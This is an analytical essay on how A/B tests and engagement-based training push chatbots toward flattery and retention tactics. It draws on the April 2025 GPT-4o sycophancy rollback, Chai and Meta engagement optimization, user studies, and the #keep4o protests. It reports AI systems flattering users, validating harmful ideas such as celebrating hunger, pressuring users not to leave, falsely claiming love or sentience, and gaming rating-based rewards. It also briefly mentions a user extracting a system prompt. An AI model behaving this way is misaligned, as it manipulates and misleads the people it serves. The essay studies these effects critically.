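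The calculation also assumes that the company measures return rates accurately. If chance accounts for half of the variance in the measured rates, the shift shrinks by a factor of √0.5, from 0.58 to 0.41. Testing each version on more users reduces this error. If 30% of users return the next day and each version has 10,000 users, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points, which could easily hide a real difference. With a million users per version, the standard error is 0.065 points. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a million would have been 0.2% of them. A company of that size can detect and reward differences too small for any of its own testers to notice.

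The correlation between warmth and return rates is the hardest number to estimate, and it need not mean that warmth brings anyone back. A new training recipe might improve a model's coding and also make it warmer. People would return for the coding, but selection would favor the warmer model all the same. The correlation can also change as versions get warmer. If users enjoy some warmth but find gushing tiresome, the correlation will eventually fall to zero or turn negative, and selection on return rates will stop favoring warmer versions.

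### What a few bits can do

Using an A/B test to pick one of five candidate models provides at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, and using one to accept or reject a single update provides at most one bit. Reward training, by contrast, uses a separate score for every answer it samples, so one might object that A/B tests provide far too little information to shape a model.

The objection is correct for elaborate behavior. Suppose a model identifies users who are about to cancel, recalls what they are anxious about and times its reassurance accordingly. If this strategy required 100 independent yes-or-no choices, then at 2.3 bits per release it would take at least 43 releases, even if every bit went toward it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so choosing between versions could not have built such a strategy from scratch.

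Selecting for warmth requires much less information, because post-training has already taught every candidate to be warm to some degree and the test only has to favor the warmer ones. Even accept-or-reject decisions, which provide one bit each, can do this. Suppose each proposed update moves the return rate up or down at random, with a standard deviation of one unit, and the company keeps only the updates that raise it. The return rate then rises by an average of 0.40 units per proposal. If warmth has a correlation of 0.5 with the return rate, it rises by an average of 0.20 of its own standard deviations per proposal, or two standard deviations over ten proposals.

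A/B tests can therefore make a chatbot steadily warmer, more agreeable or more talkative, but only if training produces the behavior first. Training can strengthen the same traits much faster, so when both favor flattery, training probably causes most of it.

### How OpenAI came to count returning users

OpenAI began tracking ChatGPT use closely in early 2023, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, when it hired an audience-measurement firm, which it has since bought, to measure how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who had joined in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money and later became head of ChatGPT, told them this was controversial. Until then, researchers had cared about whether a demonstration impressed people, and some of them asked why it would matter if anyone used the product.

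By the time of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, users' choices had become part of training. People involved told The Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by To Vima, that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to the model. People at OpenAI partly credited GPT-4o for large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

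An earlier Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), also links the model's sycophancy to this reliance on user feedback. A blog post of the same title by ziyunli quotes further passages from it. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals did not do appreciably better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because the model was so successful with users.

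If daily use rose while reasoning scores barely moved, something other than better reasoning probably brought people back. The model's manner is an obvious candidate, but ChatGPT also gained features and publicity in those two years. An internal belief about what caused the growth is also weaker evidence than an experiment.

### Version HH

Engineers hoped the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would improve the chatbot's memory, its science and coding, and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company gave live users the candidate versions that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, later known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

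HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. This team had spent years making the chatbot warmer. A member said the team found that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said Model Behavior opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI described a vaguer warning. In its second account, published on May 2, it wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that some felt the behavior was "slightly" off. This is consistent with the Slack discussion if that discussion never became part of the formal test results. If it did, OpenAI understated how specific the warning was.

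OpenAI had little data to support the warning. It had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and had a rule that the model should avoid it. Its rival Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's existing evaluations of behavior generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. The company chose to release the update even though a few experienced people disliked how it felt. It also had no automated monitoring for sycophancy in April. By contrast, in June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

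OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. In the release notes, it promised better use of memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a model that was "more proactive" in guiding conversations. The last change may have been the same trait that Model Behavior had described as eagerness to keep talking. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

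Complaints started right away. One user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives other examples, including a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs, which the chatbot wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

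OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model had to change. Late that night, it edited the system prompt as a stopgap. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had tricked ChatGPT into revealing the earlier prompt, which reportedly included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

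### The version that came back

Reports differ on which version OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, released in late March, and the Journal article in To Vima also refers to a March version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives the model name gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which would be a version from the previous November.

OpenAI almost certainly returned GPT-4o to its March version. On April 29, the company announced that it had reverted "the most recent update", and its release notes list the update before that as March 27. Returning to the November version would also have undone a January update. The confusion may come from OpenAI's API, where some models have dated names. The March version was available there under a general name, and OpenAI planned to add a dated one later, so a reader looking for the previous dated model could have found the November version.

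The difference matters because GG had problems too. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that on the Sunday before the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. Those updates included GG. In its first account, OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced behavior". Both statements can be true if GG flattered people less than HH did but more than Altman wanted.

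OpenAI could have gone back to a version before GG, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so it kept GG despite its flattery. Hundreds of millions of people were again using GG, and GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI introduced the less validating GPT-5.

Two consecutive updates that increased flattery are weak evidence of repeated selection, though they fit the pattern. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower flattery, both would raise it a quarter of the time. The published accounts also don't give the results of GG's own A/B test, so it is unclear whether high return rates influenced its release.

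### What training did and what the test did

HH flattered people before any user in the A/B test had seen it, so the test cannot have created the behavior. OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In a second, more cautious account, OpenAI said that the new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, changes to memory, and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic.

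The system prompt probably contributed as well. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior, according to Georgetown Law. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the flattery came from the prompt and how much from the reward. OpenAI judged that the Sunday-night edit to the prompt reduced much of the harm, but a new prompt can suppress behavior learned in training, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the flattery the original prompt caused.

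OpenAI wrote that it launched the update because users who had tried it in the A/B test responded positively, and this outweighed the testers' doubts. Had those users been indifferent, HH would probably have remained a discarded candidate. This satisfies the test for a goal-free explanation at the level of versions, since the flattering model reached everybody because users responded well to it, and it did not need a goal of being released.

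It is much less certain how much flattery the choice itself added. The best-of-k formula gives the gap between the winner and the average candidate. If every candidate had trained with the same thumbs reward, all of them may have flattered users about equally, and choosing another would hardly have helped. But if HH was unusually flattering, the choice mattered a great deal. Sycophancy scores for the losing candidates would show which was the case, but OpenAI's release process had no such evaluation at the time.

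The test was also a poor check on the training because OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs up, then used thumbs up, among other signals, to judge whether the new model was better. A model that has learned to please raters will do well on such a test even if its answers haven't improved. Daily return rates were a separate measure, but a user who enjoys praise may both rate it highly and come back for more, so the agreement between the two measures was weaker evidence of improvement than it seemed.

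It is still puzzling that users in the test liked a model that the public ridiculed within hours. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is plausible, but the backlash began too soon to have depended on any long-term change in use. A simpler explanation is that people in the test saw a few kind answers to personal questions, whereas people on social media saw the same kindness in response to absurd proposals and could tell that it meant nothing. The people who complained were also the most vocal users, not a random sample, so the average user may have gone on liking HH until OpenAI removed it.

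### Companion apps that optimized for retention

OpenAI used return rates to help choose between a few versions. The information limit described earlier disappears once a company trains a model to predict engagement and applies it to every reply. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, did this in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes the system and says openly that its purpose was to keep users entertained and coming back.

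Chai started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it dull. For each user message, the model wrote four possible replies, a second, smaller model scored them, and the app showed the user only the best. This selection left the main model's parameters unchanged. The best-of-k calculation applies here to replies instead of versions, and the results roughly match it. Raising the number of replies from four to eight made conversations 6.9% longer, and raising it from four to 16 made them 13.6% longer. The expected maximum rises by 0.39 and 0.74 respectively, so the formula predicts that the second gain will be 1.9 times the first, and it was 2.0 times. The paper has an "X" in place of the margin of error for the second result.

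The scoring model learned from 50 million partial conversations, labeled by users' behavior. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing, and as a failure if the user pressed a button to get a different one. Star ratings were much less useful. Chai asked for ratings on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings it received were four stars, the maximum. A scoring model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error twice that size.

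Chai then ran a 30-day test comparing three scoring models with a version of the app that had none. It assigned a separate group of new users to each version. Retention means the share of users who used the app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
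| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the first scoring model clearly did worse than the other two. All the changes are relative, and Chai did not give the underlying rates. A 30% gain could mean that 13 users in 100 remained after a month instead of 10.

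The scoring model that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back. People returned more to a chatbot whose replies they didn't want to replace, which is closer to satisfaction than to compulsion. This gives limited support to OpenAI's view that return rates are a better sign of value than time spent. The experiment didn't measure users' well-being, and on a companionship app, replies that satisfy a lonely person every evening can also deepen their dependence.

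Irvine and colleagues hoped to retrain the chatbot and the scoring model alternately, each time on the latest conversations. Meta later built such a cycle for the social characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how engineers refined a Llama 3.1 model through 15 generations, using data from real conversations, a reward model that estimated engagement, and reinforcement learning. Between July 2024 and April 2025, they compared new versions with a baseline in week-long A/B tests. Seven of the eight deployed versions raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in "breadth" and 19.4% in "depth", which presumably refer to how many people chat and how much each person chats.

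If the updates had made no difference, seven or more wins out of eight would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The gains may have come from better instruction following rather than from flattery or attachment. The share of instructions that the characters followed rose from 59% to 85% over the same period, and people may prefer a character that does as they ask. Selection in the project was still cumulative, because each generation started from what the earlier ones had learned from users.

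### Usage figures in 2026

AI companies publicize their weekly users more than any other number. In August 2025, Turley said ChatGPT was on track to reach 700 million, up from 500 million at the end of March (quoted in Willison, 2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI then missed an internal target of one billion by the end of the year and had trouble with subscribers leaving. In November 2026, Adam Fry, the company's head of consumer products, put the number at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

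A weekly total combines new and returning users, so it reveals little about retention. But with 1.2 billion weekly users, keeping one more person in a hundred from one week to the next means 12 million more people return. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) comes closer to measuring habit. It reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. The wider range suggests that people keep finding new uses for it, though more frequent use could also reflect growing reliance.

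Companies use more detailed measures internally, and these have more influence on decisions. Elon Musk has pressed his company xAI to judge its chatbot Grok by "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to it, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. This is close to the measure OpenAI says it avoids.

OpenAI returned to user feedback within months of the April rollback. An internal "Code Orange" set a target for daily users in October 2025, and in December Altman sent staff a "code red" memo asking them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that these signals included one-click ratings, and that relying on them had significantly increased daily use, according to the company's internal dashboards. Altman believed OpenAI had by then dealt with the worst effects of this approach.

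Experiments on users also decide matters unrelated to tone, such as how long a model reasons before answering. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's default reasoning time in January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It made another small cut in February after more testing. Similarly, Chai found in 2023 that adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. Users notice a delay immediately but may never notice a mistake that a few more seconds of reasoning would have prevented.

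## Which behaviors bring people back

The versions compared in an A/B test usually differ in many ways, so researchers who want to know whether a single behavior, such as flattery or warmth, brings people back have to change only that behavior. Since 2025, several groups have tried this, mostly with paid volunteers who talked to a chatbot for a few minutes to several weeks.

User feedback can fail to distinguish between liking a response, wanting to return, and being better off. A smoker may want a cigarette without enjoying it much, and be worse off for smoking it. A thumbs up is evidence that a user liked a response, and a return visit is evidence that they wanted to come back, but neither is good evidence that the conversation helped them.

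### Agreement and flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the actions of half the participants as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and those of the other half as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

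People who got the approving chatbot rated its answers 9% higher. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. But they were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants often described the approving chatbot as objective or fair, so many probably didn't notice that it was flattering them.

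This experiment compares approval with disapproval, but a company rarely has to choose between the two. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The experiment also measured people's intention to return rather than whether they returned.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version by having a second model remove validating language from the answers. They had 500 people discuss a personal problem in short conversations with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to,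 but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

In a separate trial, the same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics chosen because uncritical validation could do some harm. The sycophantic group consistently rated the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did and felt better after them. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70), although they spent as much time with them. Emotional well-being did not differ between the groups, and the researchers found no lasting benefit from the sycophantic chatbot.

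*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Hall and Hart with a similar result. The 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. They enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but felt they learned more from the challenging one. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

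The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In this study, 1,510 people made decisions such as how to divide an investment, how much to give a stranger or what earnings to predict for a company. Before some of these decisions, they talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The researchers put this choice into effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so it had a real consequence.

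The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one from which they had removed the validation. People may well prefer some agreement to none without wanting more than an ordinary chatbot already gives. The subject probably matters too. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right answer, while someone who has just fallen out with a sister may mostly want sympathy.

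If this is right, selection on user feedback should make chatbots more agreeable only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening questions to 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. That result fits the prediction, but we would also expect it if companies had begun to train against sycophancy while users still favored it.

### Warmth and claimed understanding

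The best evidence on warmth comes from a trial by Kirk and colleagues in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait, to make five versions of an open Llama model, from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1). The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user as a friend might. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and participants talked to theirs for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

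On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. A company that judged a warm model by its first few conversations would overestimate how much people would like it a month later.

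Attachment did not fade in the same way. When the week's conversations ended, people with warm versions were six points sadder than people with cold versions, and this gap widened over the month. They also became about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet the estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial could have detected quite a small benefit or harm. Warmth improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect also weakened over the month.

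Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. That is slightly below the 25% expected if each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen at random, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics.

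Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and fell at the maximum. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of 0.28, so by these figures companies could still have made their models warmer and been rewarded for it. In a sample of 100 models, relationship-seeking behavior had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale since 2023. Either selection on user feedback or deliberate design could have produced this rise.

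The trial has two important weaknesses as evidence about what brings people back. First, the researchers paid participants to return each day, so attendance can't show whether warmth draws people in. Their closest measure of voluntary behavior was whether people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end of the month. About 44% did, and the rate was highest with the moderately warm version, but on average it was no higher for warm versions than for cold ones. Second, steering the model toward warmth also made it more sycophantic, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may come from the model agreeing with people more.

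Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of approval and a friendly tone separately in one experiment. They showed 804 people a written reply that either approved or disapproved of someone's conduct, in either a machine-like tone or that of a close friend. Approval made people more willing to use the chatbot again, but the friendly tone had no reliable effect. However, a single reply is a poor test of a relationship that develops over weeks, and feeling understood seems to depend on more than tone. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, feeling understood was the only reaction to the chatbot that grew stronger from session to session, and it statistically accounted for more than half of the increase in people's inclination to ask the chatbot for advice.

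Some chatbots claim to love the user or to be conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations in the logs of people who were often already heavily involved with a chatbot, and a user in love might keep writing whatever the chatbot said.

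### Goodbyes and prompts to continue

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app, which gives it a chance to try to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to these goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37% of 1,000 farewells met with some form of emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used emotional pressure.

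They then tested whether the pressure works. After a 15-minute chat with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 people said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one such exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
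|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say first | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every kind of pressure kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did, but it rarely changed their minds. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, like the one who told the companion, "You take care of yourself too." Others were angry, which made them write more messages but not stay longer. Enjoyment explained none of the pressure's effect.

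A company that counted messages would conclude that begging works, although begging made people much more inclined to quit. The measure of quitting is weak, because people were imagining an app they had never used, and they put their intention to quit near the middle of the scale even after a neutral goodbye. Still, the rise from 46 to 70 is large, and it gives a reason to doubt that selecting for return rates would favor begging. Chai had tuned its replies for retention two years earlier and used the least pressure of the five apps, though five apps are too few to show a pattern.

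The promise of one more thing to say kept people longest and did not make them any more inclined to quit using the AI. It worked through curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it did not depend on a bond with the AI. People who received it did not enjoy the prospect of continuing any more than people who received a neutral goodbye. A company could adopt such a line after a successful A/B test and get few complaints.

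Ordinary assistants use a milder kind of prompt when they end an answer with an offer, such as turning a recipe into a shopping list. The same result may not apply to these offers, because they come before the user has decided to leave and many are useful. None of these experiments tests them. Meta's training on hearts produced fewer follow-up questions and more hearts, so prompts to continue aren't necessary for approval.

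### Memory of the user

The best experiment gives little support to the idea that a chatbot is harder to leave if it remembers a user's job, worries and family. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a version that received summaries of earlier conversations and instructions to use them. Participants rated this version's memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the version without summaries. Yet they found it no more likeable, engaging or helpful, and their well-being was no different. It did seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, by three points.

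This may be partly because a warm chatbot seems to remember people even when it doesn't. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalized than those with a cold version did. Similarly, participants in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt more understood over time, even though the chatbot had no record of previous conversations.

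These trials lasted weeks, and memory may matter more after a year. Someone who has told one chatbot about a chronic illness, a divorce and a half-finished novel would have to explain them again to another. That would make switching harder even if memory made no single conversation more pleasant. To measure this effect, an experiment would have to offer long-term users a different chatbot, with their history transferred for some and not for others.

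### Usefulness

Most people who go back to a chatbot probably do so because it helped them. Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather use the chatbot for this task or save it for a later one. Participants asked for it on the tasks where it later proved more useful and enjoyable. There was no sign that they sought it out where it most reinforced what they already thought.

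Talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. It also drew people away from their first inclinations, even though the chatbot offered more arguments for those inclinations than against them. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the reverse. A sycophantic answer can still contain a fact or an objection that the user hadn't considered, so a user can like the flattery, return for the information and be better off overall.

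Warmth may also help when the task depends on motivation. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a six-week trial of an exercise-coaching chatbot. Participants trusted the empathetic version more and tended to take more daily steps with it, but eighteen participants dropped out, so the result is only suggestive. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI companions relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Feeling understood, which draws people to sycophantic chatbots, can therefore also do them some good, at least for a while.

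### The heaviest users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the link between heavy use and well-being in two related papers. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 4,000 users and used software to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average over all users could therefore look healthy even if a few became very dependent.

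The second paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), describes a four-week trial in which 981 people sent and received over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The trial measured loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, among other outcomes. The heaviest users fared worst, which was the finding that attracted the most attention.

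The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot, not to amounts of use, so this result doesn't prove that heavy use does harm. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely people become heavy users but only 10% of the others do. The heavy users will then include 80 lonely people and 80 others, so half of them are lonely, compared with 14% of the light users. Heavy users are three and a half times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot has made nobody lonely.

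Controlling for people's initial loneliness helps but doesn't solve the problem, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both talk to the chatbot more and feel worse by the fourth. Phang and colleagues found that the effects of voice conversations depended on people's initial emotional state and how long they used the chatbot, which is a reason to expect that emotional state and chatbot use influence each other.

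Studies that follow people for longer have the same problem. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 439 users of social chatbots answered a second survey, and those who had used the chatbots more intensively at first were more engaged later. The paper also links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. But someone who is already withdrawing from friends may turn to a chatbot as a result. A better test would be to ask randomly chosen heavy users to halve their chatbot use and see whether they feel better than those who carry on as before.

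### How strong the evidence is

None of these experiments followed unpaid users to see whether a single behavior brought them back. Chai measured whether users actually returned over 30 days, but its scoring model could have favored several behaviors at once. In the grades below, a stated wish to return therefore makes an effect on actual return plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

| Behavior | Higher ratings | Longer conversations | Later return |
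|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and flattery | Shown for personal problems; reversed when excessive in decision tasks | Unsupported | Plausible |
| Warmth and claimed understanding | Shown, but fades and peaks at a moderate level | Plausible | Plausible |
| Pleading or coercion at a goodbye | Unsupported | Shown | Unsupported, and may drive users away |
| A promise of something more at a goodbye | Unsupported | Shown | Unsupported |
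| Offers at the end of ordinary answers | Unsupported | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Memory of the user | Unsupported | Unsupported | Plausible for long-standing users, because leaving costs more |

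## The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it took away a model that people had relied on for a year or more, which none of these trials did. Users protested and persuaded the company to bring GPT-4o back for paying users within days. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite a longer and better-organized campaign to keep it.

### The first removal

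OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and withdrew GPT-4o from most ChatGPT users the same day, without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some people had built working routines around a particular model, while others felt they had lost a friend. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

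Altman soon gave way, writing on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Paying users could have GPT-4o back, and OpenAI would watch how many used it before deciding when to retire it. Reports of how long the reversal took range from under 24 hours (GovTech, *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*) to three days (Platformer). They may differ because one dates the reversal to Altman's first reply and the other to a later confirmation.

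Altman also wrote a long post on X, which is reproduced in Kellogg's *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*. He called the sudden removal a mistake and said OpenAI had been tracking people's attachment to particular models for about a year. He was happy for people to rely heavily on ChatGPT if their lives were improving by their own standards, but he worried about people who felt better after each conversation while ChatGPT drew them away from their longer-term well-being. Both groups would come back every day, so OpenAI can't use return rates to distinguish them.

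### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed the 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025, which came from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and coded it for ten themes. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% expressed practical dependence, which Lai calls "instrumental dependency". About 6% expressed both, and 59% fit none of the ten themes.

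The 13% figure probably overstates how much of the protest was about work. It seems to consist mostly of 143 posts coded for "personal relevance", which Lai defines as feeling validated, confident and understood. Only 55 posts, or under 4%, fit the productivity theme. People whose work was disrupted may have complained elsewhere, without the hashtag.

Lai also tested whether losing a choice turned private grievances into claims about rights. The study used keyword lists to find posts that complained of lost choice and posts that used the language of rights, consent or democracy. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice at all, 27.7% also used rights language, compared with 14.9% of the others (risk ratio 1.85, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For explicit or coercive complaints, such as "no option" or "forced", the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Explicit complaints had no reliable link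 with grief or betrayal (ratio 1.12, 0.64 to 1.96).

| Complaint about lost choice | Posts | Also claimed rights | Also expressed grief, attachment or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The ratio of 2.05 therefore depends on the 31 posts in the last row. Sixteen of them claimed rights, compared with about five expected at the usual rate. Lai regards this as suggestive only. The choice of keywords may also explain part of the link. Lai tried to keep the lists separate, but gives "removed without consent" as an example of a coercive complaint and "consent" as an example of a rights claim. The lists also missed about seven in eight of the posts that human readers judged to be explicit complaints.

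Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one person wrote 79 posts. The confidence intervals were calculated as if every post were independent, so they are too narrow. Every post in the sample also carried the campaign's hashtag, so the study can't show what makes someone join a protest. But the #keep4o community (2026) later cited it in a press release as proof that users deprived of choice are twice as likely to join the resistance.

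The protest also differed between languages. Among 150 Japanese and English posts from August 8 and 9, the Japanese ones were mostly about loss and were significantly more likely to express attachment. The English ones contained more anger, memes and commentary on the dispute. The sample was small and drawn from several platforms, so some of the difference could come from how people use each platform.

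People had mourned chatbots before. Lai recounts that when Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions in 2023, users saw the change as their companion's death. Users of another companion app, Soulmate, described its closure similarly, though some tried to recreate their companion on a different service. The mourning wasn't limited to companion apps. Platformer reports that five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3, after Anthropic had shut off access to some of the models in that family.

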